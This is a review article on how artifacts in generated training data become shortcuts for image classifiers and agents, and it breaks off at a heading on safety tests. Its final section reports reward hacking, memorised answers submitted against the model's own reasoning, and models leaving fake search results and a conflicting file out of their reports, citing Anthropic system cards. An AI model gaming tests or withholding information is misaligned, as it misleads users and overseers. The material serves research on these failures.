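# Generation artifacts as new shortcuts in synthetic training data

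## What generated variation is for, and three ways it can fail

Synthetic training data consists of examples that a program, called a generator, has made or altered. Developers use these examples to train machine-learning models, either alongside real-world data or in place of it. A generator can be an image model that makes pictures from written descriptions, a language model that rewrites sentences, or a simulator that lays out rooms for a robot. Developers often use generators because real data is scarce or expensive, but also to add variety. Real collections mostly show things in their usual surroundings, so a model can come to depend on those surroundings. A generator can supply the unusual cases that the collection lacks. But generated examples have peculiarities of their own, and a model can come to depend on those instead.

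### Birds, backgrounds and the missing pictures

The usual illustration is Waterbirds, an image collection that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They combined photographs of birds with photographs of places, so every picture shows a waterbird or a landbird against water or land. The model has to name the type of bird. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), which reuses the collection, 95% of waterbirds in the training pictures appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, while the test pictures split each type evenly between the two backgrounds. A rule that uses only the background is therefore right on 95% of the training set.

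Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on these pictures. On new pictures with the same mix as the training set, it classified 97.3% correctly on average. On the combination of bird and background where it did worst, its accuracy was 60.0%, where random guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on the model's worst combination of label and incidental feature is called worst-group accuracy. The network had fitted every training picture, including the exceptions (only 56 of the 4,795 pictures showed waterbirds on land), but it still classified new exceptions poorly.

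The background here is a shortcut, a feature that the model relies on and that predicts the label in the training data but not where people use the model. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many more cases. Networks that recognise cows on grass fail on cows at the beach. One pneumonia detector did well on chest X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. An ordinary test set doesn't expose shortcuts because developers make it by setting aside a random part of the same collection, so the cows in it stand on grass too. A larger collection doesn't help much either if it contains the same correlations.

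The notation below comes mostly from *From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023). The label, Y, is what the model learns to predict, such as whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird. The nuisance factor, B, is an incidental property that is correlated with the label in the training data but that the model should not use, such as whether the background is water or land. The source, G, is whether an item is real or generated.

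If the model depends on B because certain combinations of Y and B are rare, an obvious remedy is to make more of them. The designer generates landbirds on water and waterbirds on land until the background no longer predicts the bird. Other methods generate nothing and get more out of the real exceptions, for example by giving most weight in training to the group with the highest error, but they need exceptions to work on. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) includes a version of the bird task with no exceptions, and a method of that kind did far worse on it. The paper's own method learns to separate bird from background with the help of 287 extra samples, then uses that separation to produce the missing pictures.

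Text has the same problem. In natural language inference, a model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Sagawa and colleagues note that words such as "never" and "nobody" strongly predict "contradiction" in the training data, so a designer might generate pairs that contain "never" but do not contradict each other. In robotics, Geirhos and colleagues describe models that adapt to details of a simulator and then fail outside it. They report that extra variation in colour, size, texture and lighting helps a lot, but generated variation may also introduce new shortcuts.

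### Three failures

Every edit has a target factor, the property it is meant to change. In a background swap, the target factor is the background. In other designs it is the feature that defines the label, as when someone turns a landbird into a waterbird and keeps the forest behind it. Anything else the edit changes, such as the sharpness of a wing or the light on the feathers, is an off-target change. A generation artifact is any property an item has because a generator made or edited it, whether or not people can see it. When one generator's artifacts form a regular pattern that makes its items recognisable, that pattern is a generator signature.

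Three things can go wrong, and they call for different repairs. All the examples in this table are invented.

| Failure | Images | Text | Environments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The item carries a generator signature | Every generated landbird on water has the same faint grid in the smooth parts of the picture | Reviews rewritten by a language model all have sentences of nearly equal length | Every generated house has lamps that cast no shadow |
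| The edit does not change the target factor | The prompt asks for a landbird on water, and the picture shows one on a lawn beside a lake | A polite complaint should become rude, and only its punctuation changes | A designer moves a key so that the robot must search for it, and a bug leaves a copy in the old place |
| The item leaks its label | The generator puts a fish in the beak of every waterbird | Captions altered so that they no longer fit their photograph are all ungrammatical | Folders that a software agent must not open all have "secret" in their names |

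Signatures arise because one program makes all the items. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) expresses this as a sum. To a network, a real image looks like an ideal image of its class plus some noise, while a generated image has an extra term that depends on the generator's fixed internal settings and hardly at all on the class. The paper derives this from how generators work but concedes that a strict proof would require seeing inside the generator. People may not notice the signature, but in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) a neural network separated real photographs of big cats and bears from generated imitations with very high confidence, even when the imitations came from state-of-the-art image models. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) cites earlier work in which barely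 noticeable artifacts damaged the features that distinguish closely related classes. It adds that many image networks rely heavily on texture, which might make them especially sensitive to artifacts.

When an edit fails, the old shortcut survives, because the pictures are still unbalanced even though the designer's records show a balanced collection. Qraitem and colleagues mention that image generators occasionally have trouble with prompts that require combining elements, and a prompt for a bird in the wrong habitat is one of these. The failure is worse when the edit was supposed to change the label. Suppose a generator is meant to turn landbirds into waterbirds, but it leaves the birds unchanged and slightly softens every picture it edits. Softness is then the only feature the model can use to tell the two labels apart.

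A label leak occurs when a model can tell an item's label from something other than the feature that defines the label. This can happen even in a fully generated collection, where a signature gives the model no information about the label but the fish in the beak still does. Leaks are a particular risk with hard negatives, such as the captions in the table. These are items altered slightly so that they no longer match their partner, and developers use them to teach models fine distinctions. Human-written data can leak labels too. The link between "never" and contradiction came from sentences that researchers paid people to write.

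### When an artifact becomes a shortcut

Most artifacts probably don't become harmful shortcuts. An artifact becomes one only if the model can detect it, it is associated with the label in the training data, it is easier to learn than the intended feature, and its association with the label is absent where people use the model.

Designers have the most direct control over the second condition. *Synthetic Simplicity* (Babu, Sathish and colleagues, 2024) found that networks classified images by source when source and label were closely tied, and that accuracy held steady when real and generated images were about equally common in each class. An artifact spread evenly across the labels carries no information about them, so it need not become a shortcut, even if it is easy to detect.

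Artifacts have to be even across all the classes the model must tell apart, though, not just across the generated ones. In the replay study above, a model learned new classes in batches, and generated images replaced photographs of the older classes. The artifacts were much the same across all the older classes, but only the newest classes had real images, so the model learned to use realness as a cue for the newest classes.

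Balancing the source over the labels as a whole is not enough either. In the bird example, suppose the designer has added generated landbirds on water and generated waterbirds on land in equal numbers. Neither the background (B) nor the source (G) now predicts the bird (Y) on its own, but the two together do, so P(Y | B) = P(Y) and P(Y | G) = P(Y), but P(Y | B, G) ≠ P(Y). As Qraitem and colleagues point out, water suggests a landbird in a generated picture and a waterbird in a real one. They also prove that, under their assumptions, adding generated images to a biased real collection always leaves some link of this kind. In use every photograph is real, so only the second half of the rule applies, and the model labels a real landbird on a lake as a waterbird, which is the error the generated pictures were supposed to fix.

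The fourth condition explains why the same artifact can be a fault in one system and appropriate in another. A program that detects fake photographs, for example, should use generator signatures. The condition also explains why developers can miss the problem. If the test images come from the same generator as the training images, the association is still present at test time. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* points out that anyone choosing between models on generated data alone would then not see that a model performs poorly on real images.

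Artifacts can lower accuracy without being shortcuts. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) warns that a classifier can learn signs of a scan's source instead of signs of the tumour, and that the risk grows with the share of synthetic scans. It also describes a simpler mechanism, in which generated scans sit in slightly different places from real ones in the classifier's feature space and blur the boundary between classes. The paper proposes both as explanations of its results. A drop in accuracy after adding generated data therefore doesn't establish that the model has learned signs of the source.

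### Simplicity bias

The third condition, that the artifact be easier to learn, is based on what researchers call simplicity bias. Many rules can fit the same training data. The usual training procedures tend to find a simple one, and they can stop there even when a more complicated rule would work better on new data.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) shows that networks can rely entirely on a simple feature and ignore more complex ones that also predict the class. The researchers made images by stacking a handwritten zero or one with a photograph of a car or a truck. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to identify the class. Shuffling the digits among the test images reduced the networks' predictions to chance, while shuffling the photographs had no effect. Yet a network trained only on the photographs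 reached 95.4% accuracy. In another experiment, with artificial data, the simple feature predicted the class 95% of the time and the complex ones always did, but the networks still used only the simple one. The researchers measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary it needs to separate the classes. They only conjecture that their findings extend beyond the data they built.

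Simplicity is not the only thing that makes a network favour a feature. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. Networks in their experiments could prefer a more available feature to a more predictive one. Size made a feature more available, so a network favoured the object that covered more of the image. On the bird pictures, shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better at classifying birds in the wrong habitat. A signature that runs through every part of an image ought to be highly available by this standard, though they did not test generator signatures.

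Simplicity bias is not absolute. According to *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023), networks do not entirely ignore complex features when the simple feature predicts the label only for some subgroups. They learn something more like a decision tree with several levels than a single yes-or-no test. A network trained on generated data might therefore learn a two-level rule such as "if there is water, check the source". This rule is harder to learn than "water means waterbird", and how readily a network learns it will depend on how easy the generator's signature is to detect.

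It also depends on the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. A rule costs L bits to write down, once, and a further D bits per example for the information that it fails to capture, so that with N examples the total is

L + N × D.

With few examples, L dominates and the simpler rule has the lower total. A more complicated but more accurate rule has the lower total once N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D. Suppose the background rule takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bird rule takes 5,000, and the bird rule saves 0.2 bits per picture. The bird rule then has the lower total after 20,000 pictures.

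The same arithmetic implies that more data can also push a network towards a signature, if the signature is complicated and predicts the label better than the intended feature does. Marty and colleagues gave each image of a handwritten digit a small watermark drawn from a bank of random patterns. Each part of the data had a different bank, so a network that memorised the patterns could work out which part an image came from. The networks relied on the digit when they had moderate amounts of data, but switched to the watermark when they had more. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976 across the configurations tested. The theory assumes that features separate cleanly, which real ones may not, and a watermark is only a stand-in for the marks of an actual generator. Still, the result suggests that a subtle signature might be safe in a small collection and become a shortcut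 in a large one.

### Four views on the remedy

Researchers have proposed four kinds of remedy. The first is to control the mix of real and generated data, either by giving every class the same share of each or by training on them in separate stages. The second is to put every class through the generator, including real examples, so that its artifacts appear under every label. The third is to filter the output, discarding edits that failed or that reveal the label. The fourth is to make generated items more realistic, or to start from real material and change as little of it as possible, so that models have less of a signature to learn.

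## Evidence that image classifiers learn which images were generated

All four remedies assume that a network can tell generated images from real ones, and that it will use the difference when that difference predicts the label. Research on fake-image detectors provides plenty of support for the first assumption. Testing the second requires experiments in which the network has a task other than detection, and researchers have run fewer of those.

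### Where the marks come from

Most image generators start from a small grid of numbers and enlarge it in steps. Many do this with transposed convolution, which spreads each number over a patch of the larger grid. The patches can overlap unevenly and leave a faint checkerboard pattern. People rarely notice a regular checkerboard in the picture, but it shows up as a grid of bright points in the picture's frequency spectrum, which separates gradual changes, such as a darkening sky, from detail that alternates from one pixel to the next.

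Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX, leave a different kind of mark. They do most of their work on a compressed version of the image, called the latent. An encoder turns images into latents and a decoder turns latents back into pixels, and the two together are called an autoencoder. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, explain why the decoder leaves a trace. They treat a photograph x as a scene s plus the random fine noise n of the camera's sensor. The latent z is too small to hold the noise. A decoder that minimises squared error therefore returns roughly the average of all the photographs that share a latent, E[x | z], and averaging cancels the noise. The variance of real photographs splits into two parts:

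Var(x) = Var(E[x | z]) + E[Var(x | z)].

The decoded image keeps only the first part. It loses mostly fine detail, so it is slightly too smooth at the smallest scale. This argument assumes that the latent contains no information about the noise and that squared error dominates the training, and neither is exactly true of current models. But the autoencoders in Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL and FLUX.1 all made larger errors on images with more fine detail (the correlations were all about 0.94).

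File compression can separate real from generated images as well as traces left by the generator can. Photographs from the web have usually gone through JPEG compression, while people often save generated images without any loss, so a network can learn compression as a sign that an image is real. Rajan and Lee (2025), in *Stay-Positive*, found a less visible case in LSUN, a large photograph collection. Its makers had compressed the pictures with WEBP and then saved them in a lossless format, so the compression could not be identified from the file type. Rajan and Lee trained one detector with LSUN among its real images and one without, then applied increasing WEBP compression to generated images. The detector trained with LSUN became much worse at telling these images from real photographs, and leaving LSUN out reduced the problem. Another detector had learned to associate shrinking with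 real images because its training procedure shrank the real photographs, which were usually larger.

*How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) adds subject matter to the list of known false cues and warns that detectors can also overfit to unidentified ones. Mixing newly generated images into a collection of web photographs probably introduces several of these differences at once.

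### Marks outside the edited region

Nebioglu and colleagues tested whether the artifacts from regenerating part of a picture, as in a background swap, stay in that part. They used inpainting, in which a generator fills in a masked region and is supposed to leave the rest unchanged. Pixels outside the mask change too, because a latent diffusion model decodes the whole picture.

One dataset contains 30,000 sets of three pictures, drawn from collections of faces, streets, rooms and general scenes. Each set has a real photograph, an inpainted version, and a copy of the inpainted version with the original pixels restored everywhere outside the mask, a step called inpainting exchange. All three went through the same JPEG settings, so a classifier could not use compression differences to tell them apart.

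The generated region is identical in the two edited versions, so a detector that looks for generated content should do equally well on both. Corvi2023, one of the strongest detectors on ordinary inpainting, fell from 94.2% accuracy there to 55.4% on the exchanged pictures, where guessing would give 50%. Two commercial services fell from over 90% to about 55%. B-Free, designed to avoid this kind of bias, held up best at 81.1%, but it scored only 56% when the mask covered a fifth of the picture or less. People also did worse on the exchanged pictures (56.2% against 63.8%), so the marks are not entirely invisible.

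The exchange might have confused the detectors only because it mixes decoded and original pixels in an unusual way. To check, the researchers varied the components separately and recorded how often Corvi2023 classified each kind of image as fake.

| Picture | Generated content | Decoded background | Called fake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untouched photograph | No | No | 1% |
| Photograph passed through the autoencoder | No | Yes | 91% |
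| Inpainted picture with the real content pasted back into the mask | No | Yes | 88% |
| Ordinary inpainting | Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Inpainting exchange | Yes | No | 11% |

The hybrid explanation doesn't fit these numbers. The third row is also a hybrid, and the detector flagged it almost as often as ordinary inpainting. A photograph with no generated content got the highest score, only because it had been through the autoencoder. The autoencoder alone accounted for 97% of the measured shift in the background's frequency spectrum.

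They also trained their own classifiers. One network reached 95.2% on ordinary inpainting but only 56.7% on exchanged pictures. A network trained only on crops of the generated regions reached 88.7% on such crops, so those regions did contain something to learn. Given the whole picture, the network relied mostly on the mark that covered all of it, as one would expect if larger features are easier to extract.

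This is a problem for background edits. If a designer uses latent inpainting to move a landbird from a forest to a lake, the decoder redraws the bird along with the lake, so the bird's feathers also carry the generator's artifacts. A classifier that ignored the background could still detect the edit. Corvi2023 performed about as well on only the unedited part of a picture (94.9%) as on the whole picture.

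Pasting the original bird back in would restore its pixels, and some common tools have a setting that does this. But the lake background, which is most of the picture, would still be generated. Such an exchange conceals small edits much better than large ones. B-Free detected 51% of exchanged pictures whose masks covered under 5% of the image and 99% of those whose masks covered over 40%. Changing the bird instead and pasting the original forest back would probably leave a much weaker trace.

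However, all of these systems were built to tell real images from fake ones, so the results can't establish that a bird classifier, which has a different task, would use the same artifacts.

### Genuine and peeled-off security labels

Wimmer, Söllinger and Uhl (2024), in *The Risk of Image Generator-Specific Traces in Synthetic Training Data*, studied an industrial classifier with a different task. A company sells holographic labels that customers scan with a phone to check that a product is genuine. Peeling a label off exposes a diagonal grid, called the VOID pattern, and the app should then reject the product. The classifier sorts scans into authentic and void. Each new label shape requires thousands of new annotated scans, so generated scans would be useful.

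The researchers had 289,309 real scans and a factory image of every label. They used two generators, BicycleGAN and Palette, to turn factory images into imitation phone scans. BicycleGAN is a generative adversarial network, a type of generator trained against a second network that is trained to detect its fakes. Palette is a diffusion model that works directly on pixels rather than latents. The researchers trained a separate copy of each generator for each class and used each copy to make 50,000 scans.

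They then trained the same classifier on different mixes, five times each, and tested it only on real scans (26,990 authentic and 2,448 void). Because the classes are so unequal, the main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. Always giving the same answer scores 50%. These are the results for scans cropped to the hologram:

| Authentic scans in training | Void scans in training | Authentic correct | Void correct | Balanced accuracy |
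| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real | Real | 99% | 84% | 91% |
| BicycleGAN | Real | 12% | 98% | 56% |
| Palette | Real | 42% | 96% | 76% |
| BicycleGAN | BicycleGAN | 99% | 69% | 83% |
| Palette | Palette | 88% | 73% | 81% |

The mixed condition did even worse on uncropped scans, which were tested only with BicycleGAN. The classifier labeled every real scan as void, giving a balanced accuracy of 50%, compared with 81% when both classes were generated.

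The Palette row for mixed data contains an error, because the average of 42% and 96% is 69%, not 76%. If 76% and the void figure are both right, the accuracy on authentic scans must have been about 56%. Either way, the mixed condition did worse than the one where both classes were generated.

Replacing generated void scans with real ones therefore made the classifier worse, even though real scans are better training material. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that the classifier had learned to separate real from generated scans. Poor quality in the generated authentic scans can't explain the BicycleGAN result, because the same kind of scans gave 99% accuracy on real authentic scans when the void scans were generated too. The errors also fit their conclusion, since the classifier assigned real authentic scans to the void class, the only class for which it had seen real examples.

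Better-looking images did not solve the problem. The usual quality score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the statistics of real and generated images inside a standard network, and lower is better. Palette scored 11.6 on authentic scans and 11.0 on void ones, against 22.7 and 35.5 for BicycleGAN. The researchers expected Palette to produce the better classifier, but it did slightly worse when both classes were generated. With mixed data, the classifier trained on Palette's images still rejected at least 44% of genuine labels, compared with 88% for BicycleGAN. Realism may have weakened the shortcut, but the classifier was still unusable. Memorisation may also explain part of Palette's good score on void scans, as its images often closely resembled particular training scans. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* similarly warns that choosing generated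 scans with typical-looking features doesn't necessarily make a better classifier.

Generating both classes still fell 8 to 10 points short of real data, and the reason is less clear. Each class had its own copy of the generator, and the frequency spectra showed repeating patterns that differed between classes as well as between generators. The classifier could have learned to tell the classes apart by these patterns, which would be useless on real scans. But BicycleGAN also never drew a VOID pattern that covered just a small part of a label, as some real ones do, and that alone might cause a classifier trained on its images to miss the small ones. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

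The researchers tried to remove the signatures with two methods from work on evading fake detectors. One subtracts the average spectral difference between real and generated images, and the other flattens the peaks in the spectrum. In the mixed BicycleGAN condition, subtraction raised balanced accuracy from 56% to 62%, while flattening lowered it to 51%. When both classes were generated, both methods worsened the results, and the patterns remained visible in the BicycleGAN spectra. The published figures for the mixed Palette condition are identical to the BicycleGAN ones, presumably because of a copying mistake, so they can't be used to tell whether removal helped there.

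### Varying how closely source follows label

Wimmer and colleagues tested only the ends of the range, where one or both classes were entirely generated. Babu and colleagues tested the range in between. They kept the two classes equal in size and set the mix with a parameter α, between 0 and 1, which is the share of real images in the first class and of generated images in the second. At α = 1 the first class is all real and the second all generated, at α = 0 the reverse is true, and at α = 0.5 each class is half real and half generated. The correlation between source (real or generated) and label is then 2α − 1, which is zero at α = 0.5.

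They ran this experiment on two tasks. In one, a small network distinguished handwritten 2s from 4s, with 6,000 training images of each. In the other, a larger network distinguished heart ultrasound images showing two chambers from those showing four, with 400 training images of each. Diffusion models made the generated images for both tasks. The test sets contained equal numbers of all four combinations of class and source (real or generated), so the researchers could test each class with the source it had lacked in training.

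At α = 1, the ultrasound network did well on real two-chamber images and generated four-chamber images, the combinations it had trained on. Its accuracy was close to zero on generated two-chamber and real four-chamber images. A network that had learned nothing would get about half of these right by chance, and one that had learned the heart views imperfectly would do better than that, so this network must have been relying on whether an image was real or generated. At α = 0 the pattern reversed, and the digits showed a similar trend. Around α = 0.5, accuracy was steady in all four combinations.

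Accuracy on the swapped combinations fell more abruptly for ultrasound than for digits as α approached the extremes. Babu and colleagues suggest that the network relies more on the easier cue when the task is harder. That seems plausible, but the two experiments also used different networks and generators, and the digit task had fifteen times as many training images. Any of these differences could be responsible.

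### Do newer generators still cause the problem?

These two studies used small, narrow tasks and generators that are now several years old. Their clearest failures also come from extreme mixes of real and generated images. Such mixes are realistic, because people usually generate one class when real examples of it are scarce or unavailable. The age of the generators is a more serious limitation, since a better generator might leave too faint a signature for a classifier to use.

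The most direct check comes from *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning*, the replay study in which only the newest classes had real images. It compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) with Qwen-Image (2025). On 100 classes learned ten at a time, average accuracy was 32.65% with the older generator and 33.27% with the newer one. Using one generator for half the classes and the other for the rest raised accuracy more, but only to about 39%.

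Some of that damage is ordinary forgetting, because a network that never revisits its old classes averaged 24.7% accuracy. Most of the rest seems to come from the difference between real and generated images. The network could still tell the classes within each batch apart, so the generated images had taught it what the old classes looked like. The researchers compared real and generated images of the newest classes to find the directions in the network's internal features that separated the two. When they subtracted the average difference and damped a few of those directions for every class, accuracy rose to 67.7%, compared with an average of 70.5% for a network trained on real images of all the classes together.

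The paper's simplified derivation suggests why the newer generator made so little difference. Let y be −1 for an old class and +1 for a new one. Write v_s for the direction in which the classes differ and v_d for the direction in which real and generated images differ. In training, old always means generated and new always means real, so the features are

z = y(v_s + v_d).

A linear classifier trained on these ends up with weights proportional to v_s + v_d. A real photograph of an old class has the features v_d − v_s. If the two directions are perpendicular, its score is proportional to

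(v_s + v_d) · (v_d − v_s) = |v_d|² − |v_s|².

A positive score means "new class", so the classifier gets the photograph wrong whenever the source difference, v_d, is larger than the class difference, v_s. A more realistic generator makes v_d shorter, but the classifier stays wrong until v_d is shorter than v_s. The derivation would also explain why subtle distinctions, such as those between heart views, are more vulnerable, since their v_s is short. Real networks are not linear and usually have more than two classes, so the derivation is best read as an illustration.

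Some evidence suggests that signatures are getting fainter. Nebioglu and colleagues found that the detector Corvi2023 scored 95.1% on inpainting by Stable Diffusion 1.4, 91.7% on SDXL and 88.2% on FLUX.1. The score was lower for models that altered the background less. It was 54.8% on RePaint, which works directly on pixels and leaves the background unchanged. Rajan and Lee found that a detector trained on an older latent diffusion model gave FLUX images higher scores for features it associated with real photographs.

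A detector trained on an old generator can miss the marks of a new one, but a classifier trained on the new generator's images can still learn them. Work on medical images also suggests that fine-scale differences between real and generated images still affect classifiers. In *Rethinking Bias in Generative Data Augmentation for Medical AI*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) corrected the high frequencies of generated brain scans, chest X-rays and retinal photographs, and classifiers trained on the corrected images did better. However, the correction also improved image quality, so the gain may not have come from removing a shortcut.

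Generated images sometimes do no apparent harm. *Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples in developing acute myeloid leukemia* trained classifiers to tell two forms of leukaemia from each other and from healthy samples, replacing the real training images with generated ones a tenth at a time until none were left. Accuracy on real patients stayed stable throughout. If the replacements were spread evenly across the classes, whether an image was generated never predicted the diagnosis, and the result matches the steady accuracy that Babu and colleagues saw at α = 0.5.

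The least certain cases are the uneven mixes in between, such as a rare disease with 80% generated scans and a common one with 20%. Babu and colleagues' curves cover that range, but only for handwritten digits and 800 ultrasound images. The 2026 replay experiment tested only the extreme.

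## How agents and language models learn the generated environment instead of the task

An agent is a program that acts in an environment and learns from the results. Unlike an image classifier, it partly determines its own training data, because its actions affect what it sees next. If an action triggers a fault in a generated environment and the fault raises the score, training makes the agent take that action more often, so it encounters the fault more.

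### Fireballs that go out

In the best-known example, *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play a level of the shooting game Doom without using the game itself while training the agent. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average above 750 over 100 consecutive runs counts as solving the level.

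The researchers first recorded 10,000 runs of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network learned to predict the next compressed frame, and whether the player would die, from the current frame, the player's action and a running memory of the game so far. The researchers then trained a very small controller, with 1,088 parameters, in this second network instead of the real game. They used an evolutionary search that favoured the versions that survived longest.

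In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from firing at all in some runs. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving, which doesn't work in the real game. The simulator was trained only on random play, so the controller could steer it into situations unlike its training data, where its predictions were wrong. The controller also had direct access to the simulator's memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the internal state of the game engine.

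To counter this, the researchers made the simulator more random. It predicts a range of possible next frames and draws one of them, and a setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are. At low temperatures, the simulator nearly always produces a likely continuation. At high temperatures, the fireballs move erratically and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason, so tricks that need a precise response from the simulator work less often. The researchers trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them on 100 runs of the real game.

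| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect simulated scores did slightly worse than chance. Choosing among the five by simulated score would have meant picking the one that did worst in the real game. Runs varied a lot (±556 steps at a temperature of 1.15), so the exact best temperature is uncertain, but the drop in real scores at low temperatures is much too large to be noise.

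At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, because the simulator never switched to the less common outcome in which a fireball appears. The controller had nothing to learn to dodge, so this result isn't really a case of exploitation. The low score at 0.50 could come from the same fault, from exploitation, or from both. Extra randomness can also make the simulator too hard, and at 1.30 the controller's real score fell again for this reason. Ha and Schmidhuber describe this as a trade-off between realism and exploitability.

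### Why training finds the errors

A little notation makes the mechanism clearer. A policy, π, is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Let J_r(π) be the average reward that the policy earns in the real environment and J_s(π) the average reward it earns in the simulator. The difference between them is the simulator's error for that policy, e(π), so

J_s(π) = J_r(π) + e(π).

Training in the simulator selects the policy with the highest total reward, whether that reward comes from being good at the task or from errors in the simulator. Suppose 1,000 policies would each survive about 200 steps in the real game, but one of them happens to put out the simulator's fireballs. Training selects that one, even though the simulator is accurate for the other 999. A longer search usually makes this worse because it tries more policies whose reward the simulator might greatly overestimate.

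*AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the Doom experiment, describes the agent as optimising against the quirks of a neural network. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) turns the same idea into a training method, which makes the simulator accurate where a policy could exploit its mistakes rather than accurate on average. One part of the method searches for the policy on which the simulator is most wrong, and the other corrects the simulator there. The paper proves that finding this policy is ita reinforcement learning problem, with the simulator's error as the reward. On continuous-control benchmarks, policies trained only in such simulators came close to the best possible performance in the target environment. The paper leaves tests on generative language models to future work.

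### Environments written or played by language models

Developers increasingly use language models to make environments for agents that book travel or edit files. In some designs, the model simulates the environment itself, writing what a website or database would have returned for each of the agent's commands. *EnvSimBench* (2026) measures how well models do this by comparing their predictions with the output of environments that run as ordinary code. It gives the model the full current state at each step, to separate mistakes in predicting the next step from mistakes in keeping track of earlier ones.

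Accuracy of this kind is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether the environment is safe to train in. If a simulator predicts 99% of steps correctly and the remaining 1% includes an easy way to get the reward, a well-trained agent might spend most of its time in that 1%. *EnvSimBench* notes that environments with unstated rules need separate validation.

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) sorts the possible differences between a training environment and the real one into four elements: what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how the environment changes in response, and what earns a reward. For example, a simulated hotel-booking system might give tidier error messages than a real one (observation) or accept commands that a real one would reject (action). It might leave a room booked after a cancellation (transition), which is the same kind of error as the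 disappearing fireballs. It might also count a booking as successful whenever the agent writes that it has made one (reward).

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) focus mostly on transitions and rewards in *LOGIGEN*. They note that many generated environments enforce business rules through separate checks in the code, so if the designer forgets one, the environment allows an action the business would forbid. They also warn against using a language model to judge success, because agents may learn to produce convincing conversations without making the required change. In their design, one language model writes the rules and builds them into a database, which rejects any action that breaks them. The reward comes from comparing the final state of the database with the correct one. The task descriptions leave out the solution so the agent has to find it.

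A model trained on 20,000 tasks of this kind succeeded on 79.5% of tasks in τ²-Bench, a benchmark of tool-using agents with tasks written by people, up from 40.7% before this training. That is reasonable evidence that the model learned something beyond the habits of one generator. But τ²-Bench is also a simulated environment, so the result is little evidence of how the model would perform with real customers. We also can't tell how much of the gain came from closing loopholes, because the comparison is only with the model before this training.

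### Leaked rewards and memorised answers

Some of the clearest figures on leaked rewards come from programming tasks, where the environment usually rewards a program for passing a set of tests. If a model can see the tests, it can write a program that only returns the expected outputs for those tests. This is a form of reward hacking, meeting the literal conditions for a reward without doing the intended task.

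Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports rates of reward hacking on difficult tasks chosen because earlier models had hacked them. An automated classifier found hacks in 64% of attempts by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 1% of attempts by Sonnet 4.5. On tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, the rate fell much less, from 85% to 53%. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released later that year, reports 0% on the difficult tasks and 55% on the impossible ones. A plain instruction not to cheat reduced the 55% to 35%. Anthropic designed these tasks to provoke cheating, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. People also write tasks with leaky tests, so the problem isn't specific to generated environments. But the gap between the difficult and impossible tasks suggests that a developer can nearly eliminate a hack on familiar tasks and still see it often when the situation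 changes.

Training environments can leak answers as well as rewards. On about 1% of the science and mathematics questions used to train Opus 4.5, the model reasoned to one answer and then submitted another. In one transcript from an intermediate version, the model repeatedly concluded in its reasoning that the answer was F but kept writing E, the expected answer in the training environment. Anthropic thinks the model most likely recognised particular questions and returned memorised answers.

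Habits from a training environment can also carry over to settings where they do harm. Anthropic trains its models to ignore prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material such as a web page. In a test of an earlier version of Opus 4.5, an automated auditor supplied invented search results about Anthropic closing one of its research teams in a scandal. The model gave the user a cheerful summary of the field that omitted this. In another test, an error by the auditor produced two conflicting versions of a file, and the model reported only the harmless one.

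Anthropic attributes both omissions to its prompt-injection training. For the first, it had some evidence from inside the network, where features associated with prompt injection, and with ignoring it, became active when the model processed the fake results. The model correctly treated the results as fake, but it should have mentioned them to the user, who might have wanted to know.

### Recognising an artificial safety test

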